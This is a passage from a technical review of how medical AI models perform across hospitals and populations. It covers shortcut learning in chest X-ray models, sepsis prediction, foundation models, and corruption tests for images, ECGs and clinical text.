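In the studies of deployed models, 95% of the patient groups came from high-income or upper-middle-income countries and none from a low-income country. China supplied 29% and the United States 19%. The imbalance dates back to at least 2019. Celi, Cellini and colleagues (2022), in *Sources of bias in artificial intelligence that perpetuate healthcare disparities*, traced the data behind a sample of clinical AI papers from that year and found that 41% of the datasets were American and 14% Chinese.

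Dosing of the blood thinner warfarin illustrates the risk. The dose people need varies about threefold across ethnic groups, partly because of genetic differences. *Machine Learning for Warfarin Therapy* reviews models that recommend a dose. Seven of the studies it covers claimed external validation, but none had tested a model in a different ethnic population. Most had used patients from another period at the same institution. The review found no studies from Africa or South America.

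Populations can also differ in what causes a disease. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncology* warns that liver cancer models trained mostly on patients with viral hepatitis may not work for people whose cancer developed from alcohol or fatty liver disease.

Even researchers who look for under-represented patients often find too few. In *Integration of clinical and proteomic risk factors enhances prognostic modelling*, the researchers calculated that they needed more than 470 people to test their models of diabetes complications properly, but they had only 80 people of Asian ancestry and 54 of African ancestry. A more diverse dataset may also lack the information a model needs. *Population-specific dementia risk prediction using deep transfer learning in diverse populations* describes models built mainly on UK Biobank, where fewer than 5% of participants are from non-White ethnic groups. The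 researchers then tested the models on All of Us, a more diverse American cohort, but could match only 23 predictors. Participants there had also been followed for a median of only 3.7 years, so the researchers could check how well the models ranked people by risk but not whether the predicted risks were right.

### A pneumonia model that recognised the hospital

Reviews can measure how much performance changes, but individual cases are better at explaining why. In an early and influential example, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a neural network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUC for pneumonia was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two sources and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

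The AUC of 0.931 was misleading because pneumonia was much more common at Mount Sinai (34.2%) than at the NIH (1.2%). A rule that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one would have had an AUC of 0.861. When Zech and colleagues scored the network on each source separately, its AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

The network could easily have detected where an X-ray came from. The researchers trained a second network to identify the source, and it did so correctly for more than 99.9% of the images from both sources. Most parts of the image contained usable clues, and the metal markers that technicians place on patients to distinguish left from right were especially informative.

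The researchers checked whether such clues affected the diagnosis by building training sets that differed only in how pneumonia cases were divided between the sources. Every set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new X-rays from both sources | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

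The more strongly an X-ray's source predicted the diagnosis, the better the network seemed to perform on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on, but none of that improvement carried over to Indiana. Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so the figures in the last column are imprecise, but the gap in the bottom row is far too large to be due to chance.

This is shortcut learning, in which a model picks up a feature that accompanies the diagnosis in its training data but is not a sign of the disease. A hospital that builds a model only for its own use can have the same problem. At Mount Sinai, the wards and the emergency department used portable X-ray machines from different manufacturers, and a network could tell their images apart every time. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so a model could use the type of machine as a clue to the diagnosis. The emergency department's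 images were also stored with the colours inverted, which the researchers discovered only when they looked through the images by hand. A doctor who sees one X-ray and one score at a time would have little chance of noticing.

### Covid-19 models and their shortcuts

A more extreme case came during the pandemic, when several teams trained covid-19 detectors on X-rays of infected patients from one source and uninfected patients from another. The detectors could then predict the diagnosis from any consistent difference between the sources, rather than from signs of the disease.

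DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt detectors of this kind. Their positive examples were 408 images, mostly from figures in scientific papers, and their negative examples were X-rays from the NIH. The detectors did well on new images from the same collections but lost half of their performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The researchers then trained detectors on the Valencia data, where the positive and negative images came from the same region. These detectors also did well on new images from their own source but poorly on images from elsewhere.

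DeGrave and colleagues considered less worrying explanations. Simpler models had the same problem, so network size was not the cause. Some infected patients have normal-looking lungs, which might have made the Spanish test unfairly hard, but the gap remained when the researchers counted only images in which a radiologist had seen signs of covid-19.

The researchers then edited the X-rays to see what changed the detectors' predictions. Pasting in a left-right marker typical of the positive images raised the predicted odds of covid-19, and pasting in one typical of the negative images lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the odds, apparently because infected patients had been positioned differently. The detectors may have learned some genuine signs of the disease too, since maps of what influenced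 their predictions sometimes highlighted the lungs. But the researchers concluded that these signs accounted for only a minority of the detectors' performance.

They also conclude that some shortcuts work at the new hospital too, which weakens the case for relying on external validation alone. If more men than women are infected in both places, a network that can detect a patient's sex from an X-ray will score well in both, and the external test will not reveal the shortcut. Zech and colleagues give a more dangerous example. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, which is easy to see on an X-ray. A model that has learned to detect the tube could pass tests at many hospitals and then miss untreated patients in an emergency department.

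A systematic review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable imaging models. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason and introduces free software that screens large image collections for problems before training. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a more targeted check, in which researchers trained classifiers to respond to a property with no medical meaning, such as an image's sharpness or contrast. If one of these classifiers can separate the covid-19 X-rays from the others, the collection contains a shortcut. The researchers found shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, and none in three collections curated by medical professionals. The check covers only the properties that someone thought to test, so a clean result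 cannot replace a trial at other hospitals.

### A sepsis score that followed the doctors

A model can also depend on what clinicians do. The first Epic Sepsis Model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the score could rise after staff had started to act. An alert at that point may count as a correct prediction, but it gives them little new information. Prescribing habits also differ between hospitals, so the same input means different things in different hospitals.

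Andrew Wong and others published one of the critical outside tests of this model in 2021. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC across such tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. In their later study of the second version, Wong and colleagues say the likely causes of the poor results include the use of antibiotics, as well as training and test labels that did not match a clinical definition of sepsis.

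Epic released that second version, which uses a standard clinical definition of sepsis, in 2022. Because the original model kept running silently, Wong and colleagues could compare the two on the same patients. The original had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 at the four health systems, and the new model did better at every one. They then repeated the test using only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, which are the earliest signs that a doctor suspects sepsis. The new model's AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Among the patients it correctly flagged, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the doctors' first order, depending on the site.

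These results probably overstate the model's performance. Its scores are unreliable in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory but 30% at Michigan. The definition of sepsis also requires a culture and antibiotics, so an untreated case does not count as a miss. An alert may also prompt clinicians to order the culture and antibiotics that make a patient count as a case, although sepsis rates did not change after the new model was introduced.

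The new model performed best at sites where most sepsis began in the emergency department, and worst at the two specialist centres, where patients were more complex and often developed sepsis later in their stay. The researchers found no major differences in performance by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those that followed from different rates of sepsis. Since all four health systems had tuned the model first, the study cannot show how well an untuned copy would perform at a new site.

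### Do foundation models generalise better?

A foundation model first learns general patterns from a very large collection of data, usually without labels for any particular disease. Developers then fine-tune it, or train it further, on a smaller set of labelled examples for one task. They hope that training on such broad data will make the model depend less on the peculiarities of one hospital.

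RETFound is a model pretrained on 1.6 million retinal images. In *How Generalizable Are Foundation Models When Applied to Different Demographic Groups*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned it on data from an Asian population. They compared it with a conventional model pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, and given the same fine-tuning.

| Task | AUC of RETFound | AUC of conventional model |
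|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing glaucoma | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Diagnosing coronary heart disease | 0.628 | 0.621 |
| Predicting stroke within three years | 0.557 | 0.543 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Even with much less local data for fine-tuning, when pretraining should help most, RETFound's advantage was at most 0.03 and still not significant. The study did not test RETFound without fine-tuning, so it cannot show how much accuracy the model loses in an Asian population. The results do suggest that pretraining on more than a million retinal images, gathered mostly elsewhere, helped little more in this population than pretraining on everyday photographs. One response is to gather more varied data. The Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) has announced Global RETFound, a project in which institutions can train a model on their own patients' data and share only the resulting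 weights, so the data stays on site.

The results of some foundation models also depend on how users word their questions. Users can ask certain chest X-ray models about a disease in words, without fine-tuning. *Beyond the Prompt* (Fay, 2025) found that changing the wording could change the share of sick patients detected by up to 56%, even on familiar kinds of data. Combining several wordings greatly improved the results. Two hospitals with the same model and similar patients could therefore get quite different results if they worded their questions differently.

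Broad training has not removed differences in performance between demographic groups either. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2022) found significant differences by sex and race in ten of 12 comparisons for a foundation model, compared with four for a conventional model. *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2024) found larger gaps between groups for a foundation model than for radiologists. That model could also identify patients' demographic characteristics from an X-ray better than radiologists could, so it could use them as shortcuts. *Foundation Models Fail to Close Fairness Gaps in Medical AI* (2025) compared foundation models with conventional training on 243,331 chest X-rays and found that the foundation models did not close fairness gaps.

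Developers can try to correct such gaps, for instance by giving each group its own threshold so that the model misses the same share of cases in each. There is little reason to expect the same correction to work at another hospital, because the right thresholds depend on how the scores are distributed among local patients, and for the second Epic model they differed widely between health systems. A new hospital would have to check the error rates for each group again.

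### Where models transferred well

The most encouraging result for foundation models comes from health records. *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model* describes a model trained on the records of 2.57 million patients at Stanford Medicine in California. The researchers adapted it to two different settings, The Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto and the American MIMIC records. Across eight prediction tasks, it matched conventional models trained from scratch on all the local data. When labelled examples were scarce, it did 13% better.

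Sepsis models show a similar contrast. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* lists one model whose AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.75 on outside patients, and another that reached about 0.82 at an outside site after researchers retrained it on some of that site's data. The models and their tasks differed, so retraining may not explain the whole difference.

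Some models have kept most of their performance at a new site without any adaptation. When Zech and colleagues trained a network on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone, its AUC was 0.802 there and 0.756 in Indiana. A network trained only on NIH images had an AUC of 0.750 at NIH and 0.725 in Indiana. Neither drop was statistically significant, but Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the test could easily have missed a real drop. Both networks did significantly worse at each other's hospitals, so a model that does well at one new site may still do worse at another.

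Adaptation is more dependable, but it needs local data, which small hospitals lack. The Stanford model may partly ease this shortage. After further training on a hospital's unlabelled records, it matched a conventional model trained on all the labelled examples while using fewer than 1% of them. A hospital would still need enough records for that further training, staff able to do it, and enough labelled cases to check the result.

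## Testing on degraded images and signals

A model can fail even on patients like those it was built for if its input is poor. Patients move during scans, electrodes come loose, and software compresses images to save space. Noise sensitivity is how much a system's output changes or worsens when such faults degrade its input but the patient's condition is the same. Developers can measure it with a corruption test, which has four steps:

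1. Choose degradations that occur in practice, such as motion blur on an MRI scan.
2. Set several severities for each one, from barely visible to severe.
3. Apply each degradation at each severity to a fixed set of test cases with known answers.
4. Compare the model's performance on the degraded cases with its performance on the clean originals.

When a model does worse at a new hospital, the reason may be that the patients there are harder to classify. A corruption test avoids this problem because it compares clean and degraded inputs from the same patients. Developers can run the same kind of test on text, where the typical faults are omissions and mistakes.

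### The noise stress test for heart monitors

The method goes back at least to 1984, when George Moody, Warren Muldrow and Roger Mark published a noise stress test for arrhythmia detectors. These programs look for abnormal heartbeats in an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Many patients wear a portable recorder while they go about their day, and their movements disturb the signal.

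The recordings for the test are still available in the *MIT-BIH Noise Stress Test Database* on PhysioNet, an online archive of medical data based at MIT. Researchers recorded real noise from active volunteers by placing electrodes on their limbs where the heart's signal did not show. They captured slow drift, muscle activity and electrode motion. Electrode motion causes the most trouble because it can look like an abnormal heartbeat and simple filters cannot remove it. The researchers added this noise to two clean ECGs at six levels. In each recording, the first five minutes are clean, and then two noisy minutes alternate with two clean ones.

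The noise level is expressed as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in decibels (dB):

SNR = 10 × log₁₀(S / N)

S is the signal's power and N is the noise's power. The six levels run from 24 dB, where the signal is about 250 times as powerful as the noise, to −6 dB, where the noise is about four times as powerful as the signal.

Measuring S is harder than it looks. The average power of an ECG rises with the heart rate, but a faster pulse does not make each beat easier to detect. PhysioNet's *nst*, the manual for the program that adds the noise, explains that the program uses the height of the sharp spike in each beat instead. It measures the first 300 normal beats, discards the largest and smallest 5%, averages the rest to get a height h, and sets S to h²/8. For N, it splits five minutes of noise into one-second pieces and measures how far the noise in each piece strays from that second's average.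 This largely ignores slow drift, which rarely troubles a detector. The program again discards the extremes, then averages the rest and squares the result. Finally, it multiplies the noise by a factor a to reach the chosen level:

SNR = 10 × log₁₀[S / (a² × N)]

Suppose the spikes are 2 millivolts high and the noise averages 0.25 millivolts. Then S is 0.5 and N is 0.0625, so S is eight times N and the SNR is about 9 dB. The program must multiply the noise by the square root of 8, or about 2.8, to reach 0 dB, and by about 5.6 to reach −6 dB.

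The correct label for each beat comes from the clean original, so it is known even where noise makes the ECG unreadable. PhysioNet recommends starting from ECGs that the detector reads almost perfectly, so that any errors are due to the noise. The main result is the lowest signal-to-noise ratio at which the detector still performs acceptably. The clean stretches also show how quickly the detector recovers after the noise stops.

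According to PhysioNet's *Noise stress testing*, EC38, a standard for portable ECG recorders, requires manufacturers to report performance on these recordings but sets no required level. Firoozabadi, Gregg and Babaeizadeh, of Philips Healthcare, added the same kinds of recorded noise to other ECGs to create 3,193 test signals. They found that some measurements tolerate much more noise than others, so a single noise limit for all of them could let through invalid results or discard valid ones.

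### Corruption error

For images, most researchers follow the design in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), which was developed for everyday photographs. Its test set, ImageNet-C, applies 15 degradations, such as blur, fog and JPEG compression, at five severities each. It measures average performance under ordinary faults, whereas tests of adversarial robustness measure the worst case, in which someone designs a small change to fool the model.

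Some degradations are harder than others. Fog, for instance, often hides more of an object than a change in brightness does. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a model's errors by those of a baseline, an early network called AlexNet. Let E₀ be the model's error rate on clean images and E₁ to E₅ its error rates at the five severities of one degradation. Let B₀ to B₅ be the same figures for the baseline. Then:

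corruption error = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (B₁ + B₂ + B₃ + B₄ + B₅)

relative corruption error = [(E₁ − E₀) + … + (E₅ − E₀)] / [(B₁ − B₀) + … + (B₅ − B₀)]

The first formula compares total errors and the second compares how many errors the degradation added. Researchers average each over all the degradations and usually multiply by 100. Here is an invented example for a single degradation:

| | Clean | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Corruption error | Relative corruption error |
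|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20% | 25% | 30% | 35% | 45% | 55% | 1 | 1 |
| Model A | 8% | 10% | 14% | 22% | 34% | 46% | 126/190 = 0.66 | 86/90 = 0.96 |
| Model B | 30% | 31% | 32% | 34% | 37% | 41% | 175/190 = 0.92 | 25/90 = 0.28 |

Model B has a much better relative score than Model A, but it makes more mistakes on clean images and at every severity except the worst. Its relative score is good because it was already wrong so often that the degradation added few new errors. A model that labeled every scan normal would have a relative corruption error of 0, since noise would never change its output. The relative measure shows how much damage a degradation does, but a hospital choosing between the two models should look first at their absolute error rates at the severities it expects to see.

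ResNet-50, a later network than AlexNet, had a lower error rate on clean photographs (23.9%, down from 43.5%) and a lower average corruption error (76.7, down from 100). But Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no improvement in relative corruption error, because the later network did better on degraded photographs mainly by doing better on all photographs.

They also propose a test of stability, which counts how often a model's answer changes across a sequence of nearly identical images, such as a photograph that slides sideways one pixel at a time. A hospital could run such a test on unlabelled scans, because it doesn't require the correct answer. But a model that gave the same wrong answer for every image in a sequence would get a perfect score.

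### Benchmarks for medical images

Medical benchmarks need their own degradations because effects such as snow and fog don't occur in MRI scans. For *MedMNIST-C*, Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2024) reviewed the literature on what goes wrong with each type of image, then built degraded versions of 12 public datasets covering nine types of imaging. All 12 include JPEG compression and pixelation. Other degradations are specific to the type of image, such as air bubbles on pathology slides, grainy "speckle" on ultrasound, and the black corners that a dermatoscope (a skin magnifier) leaves on photographs.

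Some of these datasets have many more images of one class than another, so Di Salvo and colleagues used balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for each class. They put the corresponding error rates into the two formulas above, again with AlexNet as the baseline.

| Network | Balanced accuracy, clean | Balanced accuracy, degraded | Corruption error | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
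| AlexNet | 78.7% | 62.9% | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet50 | 75.4% | 56.2% | 131.5 | 166.1 |
| DenseNet121 | 79.8% | 59.4% | 114.8 | 148.4 |
| VGG16 | 80.5% | 65.9% | 93.0 | 114.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 78.9% | 72.0% | 76.3 | 59.9 |

The networks' accuracies were within about five percentage points of each other on clean images, but the best and worst were almost 16 points apart on degraded ones. Accuracy on clean images was therefore a poor predictor of which networks would do well on degraded images. Results on everyday photographs were also a poor predictor, since ResNet50 did well on ImageNet-C but worst on the degraded medical images. Di Salvo and colleagues suspect that this is partly because medical training sets are smaller.

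VGG16's accuracy fell by 14.6 points, less than AlexNet's 15.8, yet its relative corruption error is higher. This is probably because the last column averages separate ratios, one for each degradation in each dataset. Where AlexNet lost almost no accuracy, the ratio has a tiny denominator and can be enormous, so a few such cases can dominate the average. This is another reason to read the accuracies first.

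More recent benchmarks test vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and reply in words. Imam, Marew and Yaqub (2026), in *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*, introduce MediMeta-C, which applies a range of degradations to additional medical datasets and is designed for use with MedMNIST-C. They tested five medical models on five types of imaging and found that performance fell severely.

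*MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses 40 degradations. Twelve are general, such as blur and rotation, and 28 imitate faults of particular equipment, such as the streaks that metal implants cause on CT scans. It also sets severity differently from MedMNIST-C, whose researchers chose the settings for each degradation in each dataset, so severity 3 of blur and severity 3 of noise may not be equally bad. Cui and colleagues measured how similar each degraded image was to its original, using an index called SSIM that equals 1 for identical images. A search program adjusted each degradation until the index fell within a target range, from 0.90–0.98 at the mildest level to 0.50–0.59 at the most severe. This makes levels more comparable, but the index measures change across the whole image, not loss of diagnostic information, so a small reflection that covers a polyp would barely alter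 it.

Part of the benchmark covers segmentation, in which a model outlines a structure such as a tumour. Nine of the 15 most damaging degradations were specific to medical equipment, so a test that used only general ones would have missed many of the worst failures. But the average losses were small. Cui and colleagues scored each outline from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the correct one, and the score fell by an average of 0.019 for brain MRI and 0.050 for endoscopy.

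The losses also depended on how developers had adapted the model to the task. The average loss was 0.025 when they retrained all of its weights and 0.048 when they used LoRA, which trains only a small number of added weights. Imam and colleagues, however, recommend low-rank adaptation, the family of methods to which LoRA belongs, as a way to improve robustness. They were adapting an existing model to cope better with degradation, whereas Cui and colleagues compared LoRA with full retraining, so low-rank adaptation could be better than no adaptation but worse than full retraining.

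For vision-language models, results varied greatly by task:

- **Answering questions about an image.** Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accurate model on clean images, at 67.0%, but lost 36.1 points when the images were degraded. MedGemma, a medical model, lost only 3.1.
- **Locating a finding.** After adaptation with LoRA, MedGemma located 65.4% of findings on clean images and 22.3% on degraded ones.
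- **Writing a caption.** Scores hardly changed for any model.

The study also reports that no single degradation caused a loss of more than about 8 points in question answering, which is hard to reconcile with Gemini's 36.1 unless the two figures cover different models or severities. Cui and colleagues conclude that adapting a model to a task makes it more fragile, but the unadapted general-purpose models could locate only 0–10% of findings on clean images, so they had little accuracy to lose. Caption scores may have stayed stable partly because the scoring method counts words shared with a reference caption, so a caption that put the tumour on the wrong side could keep most of its score.

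### Small faults and misleading averages

Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, asked models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and MedGemma to classify images as normal or diseased. They used 200 images of each of three types and added noise, motion, uneven brightness, cropping or rotation. The distortion was either "weak", leaving the image readable, or "strong", making it too distorted for anyone to classify reliably. Newer general-purpose models have since replaced GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

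| Image type | Accuracy on originals | Relative change with weak faults |
|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 64.5% | −3.34% |
| Retinal scans | 60.2% | −9.06% |
| Chest X-rays | 60.4% | −10.46% |

The changes are proportions of the original accuracy, not percentage points. If both chest X-ray figures cover the same models, accuracy fell from 60.4% to about 54%. That may sound modest, but half the images were normal, so a coin toss would score 50%. The models were only about ten points better than a coin toss to begin with, and they lost more than half of that advantage. (Cheng and colleagues counted refusals as errors, which probably understates the ability of the more cautious models.)

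Some failures were also much larger than the average. BiomedCLIP, a medical model, fell from 76% accuracy on the original chest X-rays to 46.6% when weak noise was added. Cropping, however, made Claude 3.5 Sonnet 13.3% better at detecting brain tumours, perhaps because it removed blank background. On chest X-rays, the Claude models detected more of the diseased lungs when the images were degraded, but their overall accuracy fell, so anyone who looked only at sensitivity would have concluded that poor images improved the models. Cheng and colleagues think the models mistook the image faults for disease.

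When images were too distorted to read, the models usually answered anyway. On average, they flagged poor quality in only 11.5% to 19.4% of such images, depending on the type. Rejecting unreadable images is a separate problem from reading slightly degraded ones.

### Training with noise

One remedy is to include degraded images in the training data. Di Salvo and colleagues tried this with ResNet18, a small network. Without degraded images in its training data, ResNet18 had an average AUC of 0.841 on the degraded test images.

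| Training method | Average gain in AUC |
|---|---|
| Generic random changes to colour, contrast and so on | 0.039 |
| Medical degradations, excluding the category used in the test | 0.040 |
| Medical degradations, including those used in the test | 0.092 |

More than half of the 0.092 gain depended on training the network on the same faults used in the test. When the test used other faults, training on medical degradations was hardly better than training on generic changes. For one set of microscope images, the gain was 0.093 with faults seen in training and 0.009 with new ones. For this reason, Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage researchers from training on the degradations in their benchmark. They cite earlier work in which training on one kind of blur did not prepare a network for other kinds. A developer who reports that a product passed a corruption test should therefore state which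 degradations were in its training data.

Training with noise can also change which mistakes a model makes. In *A Noise-Aware Robustness Evaluation Framework for Breast Cancer Classification in Ultrasound Imaging*, Arriz-Jorquiera, Bakht and colleagues (2026) studied this with 780 ultrasound scans from 600 women, labelled normal, benign or malignant. They compared a small custom network with Inception V3, a larger network already trained on other images. On clean images, Inception V3 was about 91% accurate and detected 83% of the cancers, while the custom network was 72% accurate and detected 49%.

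The researchers then added three types of noise at three levels. At the highest level, the custom network lost about 26 points of accuracy under Gaussian noise (random fluctuations in brightness), and Inception V3 lost about 32 under Poisson noise, which varies with the brightness of the image. Inception V3 increasingly labelled cancers as benign. The custom network sometimes caught more cancers than before, but only because it labelled more images as malignant, whether or not they showed cancer.

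Next, the researchers trained each network on the same type and level of noise as in the test. The custom network's accuracy under severe Gaussian noise rose from about 46% to 72%, the same as on clean images. But both it and Inception V3 detected a smaller share of the cancers than they had before the noise training.

To see how both can happen, suppose a test uses 200 noisy scans, 50 of which show cancer, and the network's accuracy rises from 46% to 72%, as it did in the study.

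| | Before noise training | After noise training |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers caught | 40 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Other scans correctly cleared | 52 of 150 | 119 of 150 |
| Accuracy | 92 of 200 (46%) | 144 of 200 (72%) |
| Balanced accuracy | 57% | 65% |
| Cancers missed | 10 | 25 |

Accuracy improves because the 67 additional women correctly cleared outnumber the 15 additional cancers missed. Balanced accuracy, the measure that MedMNIST-C uses, improves too, so only separate results for each class reveal the additional missed cancers. Those results also help to identify a remedy. In this example, the network has become better at telling cancers from other scans but less likely to classify a scan as malignant, so lowering its threshold might recover some of the missed cancers.

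The size of these effects is uncertain. The dataset includes an outline drawing of each lesion, and the researchers fed these drawings to the networks as separate images. They did not keep a scan and its outline together when dividing the data, so one could be in the training set and the other in the test set, which may have inflated accuracy. Training on exactly the noise used in the test also made the task easier than it would be in a hospital, which cannot know in advance how noisy its next scan will be. *Noise-robustness test for ultrasound breast nodule neural network models as medical devices* describes a more realistic method, in which researchers added one of three types of noise, at random intensities, to 60% of 8,617 training images.

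People generally cope better with noise than models do. Lerch, Huber and colleagues (2024) found in *DreamOn* that radiologists outperformed networks on noisy breast ultrasound images, even when the networks had been trained with existing methods for improving robustness. Their own method, which adds artificially generated images to the training data, helped substantially when noise was high. Muldrow, one of the creators of the noise stress test, had already observed in the thesis *CALVIN* (1987) that human experts were far better than automated detectors at reading noisy ECGs. These findings give some support to assistive design, because a clinician may be able to read an image on which the model fails, but only if the clinician looks at the image itself and not just at the model's output.

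### Does simulated noise predict real failures?

The main objection to corruption tests is that artificial faults may not resemble real ones, and researchers who use these tests often concede this. *An Efficient Cross-Modal Interaction and Dynamic Fusion Network*, which tests a breast ultrasound model with Gaussian noise, states that this noise cannot substitute for the noise and complex faults of real ultrasound.

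PhysioNet answers two versions of this objection to the noise stress test. To the objection that not all noise simply adds to the signal, PhysioNet agrees but replies that most of the troublesome noise in ECGs does. To the objection that the added noise may differ from noise in clinics, it replies that the noise was recorded from moving people with standard recorders and closely matches the noise in ordinary recordings. Both replies are persuasive for ECGs but weaker for the image benchmarks, which generate most of their faults by formula. Blur, for example, mixes neighbouring parts of an image together rather than adding anything to it.

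Test results also depend on how severely the images are degraded. *A synergistic framework integrating global context and structural features* describes another breast ultrasound model, trained only on clean images. Its score for finding lesions fell by at most 1.47% under noise and blur, while Inception V3 lost about 32 points of accuracy. The two tests differed in task and model, but also in the amount and kind of noise. Neither result shows how many errors to expect in a clinic. To estimate that, a hospital would need to know how often its own scans are as bad as the test images.

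Real faults also occur together and are not spread evenly among patients. A corruption test adds the same noise to recordings from healthy and sick patients, but PhysioNet points out that physical activity can cause both noise in an ECG and a temporary shortage of blood to the heart. The recordings that matter most may therefore be among the noisiest, in which case a test with evenly spread noise would underestimate how many of these shortages a detector misses.

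The most direct evidence comes from Cheng and colleagues, who repeated their test on real photographs of the retina from 147 Chinese hospitals. They chose 100 good photographs and 100 poor but readable ones, half of each from patients with diabetic retinopathy. Most models were less accurate on the poor photographs, as expected from the simulations. MedGemma was affected most. Its accuracy fell by 41% and its specificity by 77.5%, so it wrongly reported disease in many more healthy eyes. The simulated faults caused much smaller losses on average. However, MedGemma recognised unreadable images better than expected from the simulations, flagging 78% of them.

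This comparison cannot settle the question, because the simulations used brain images, chest images and a different kind of retinal image. The good and poor photographs were also separate samples, so the eyes in them may have differed in other ways. For example, cataracts blur photographs of the retina and are more common in older people. A better test would use a good and a poor image of the same patient, taken on the same day, and check whether simulated faults in the good image led to the same errors as the real faults in the poor one.

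For now, a bad result on a corruption test is more informative than a good one. If a model fails when an image is slightly blurred, it has a weakness worth investigating, even if the blur is artificial. Passing is weaker evidence because the model may still fail on faults that nobody simulated. Developers can make these tests more realistic by using noise from the equipment that the model will depend on. *A method to extract realistic artifacts from electrocardiogram recordings* describes how to do this for ECGs. Developers take a recording from a healthy volunteer, line up the heartbeats and subtract the typical beat. This leaves the device's noise, which they can add to clean test recordings.

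## Testing language models on imperfect clinical information

Researchers who test language models have to distinguish between two kinds of change to a text, whereas a corruption test for images assumes that the right answer stays the same as the image gets worse. A harmless change alters the wording or layout but not the clinical facts, so the model's answer should stay the same. For example, a patient's message can be full of spelling mistakes and still contain every fact a doctor needs. A material change removes, replaces or contradicts a fact that the answer depends on, as when a tidy referral letter leaves out the one test result that matters. The model should then give a different answer or ask for more information.

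In an invented case, a doctor asks whether the antibiotic nitrofurantoin suits a 71-year-old woman with a bladder infection. The drug is a good choice only if her kidneys work reasonably well, which doctors judge from a blood result called the eGFR.

| Version | What the model receives | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No known allergies, eGFR 85 | Yes |
| Harmless change | "no allergys!! egfr 85, is nitrofurantion ok??" | Yes |
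| Changed result | No known allergies, eGFR 20 | No, choose another drug |
| Missing result | No known allergies, no eGFR | Ask for the eGFR |
| Contradiction | eGFR 85, "no known allergies", and an old letter describing a severe reaction to nitrofurantoin | Point out the conflict and ask about it |

A model that answered yes every time would look perfectly stable, but it would be wrong in the last three rows.

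### Three measures

The **rate of changed answers** is the share of cases in which the altered input produces a different answer from the original. It should be low after harmless changes and high after changes that should affect the answer, like the lower eGFR. Language models often answer the same question differently when asked again, so researchers also have to rerun the original input. If 12% of answers change when a message contains typing errors, but 5% change when researchers rerun the original, the typing errors account for about 7 percentage points.

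**Accuracy after the change** is the share of altered cases that the model gets right. This measure is meaningful only if the altered cases still have a right answer. When the eGFR is missing, an answer of yes can be correct only by luck.

The **rate of appropriate abstention** is the share of cases with too little information in which the model declines to answer or requests the missing details. A model that abstained on every case would score 100%, so researchers also need to count how often it abstains on complete cases.

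### Typing errors and tone

*Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, 2026) tested a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, an older language model trained on medical text. The main text does not give the versions of GPT and Llama. All three models judged the sentiment of tweets and sorted medical abstracts by disease, and all but BlueBERT answered questions about a patient's notes. The researchers added typing errors, replaced words with others that sound alike, or deleted words, each at three levels.

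Performance improved or fell by less than 5% in 40 of the 72 combinations of model, task, fault and level. (The headline figure, 151 of 270, counts each combination three or four times, once for each metric.) Deleting words reduced performance the most. In four of the 24 combinations with deletions, performance fell by more than half, which never happened with typing errors or sound-alike words.

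However, deleting words often changes the input materially. In one of the paper's questions, about how a drug affected a patient, deletions reduced "scleral icterus and overall quality of life" to "scleral and overall quality of". The researchers still scored the model against the original answer, so a model that asked what the question meant would have lost marks. A higher score can also mislead. One model classified an abstract about gallbladder cancer as a tumour, but the answer key listed it as digestive disease. Garbling the words "carcinoma" and "cancer" made the model "correct", although it had less information about the patient's condition.

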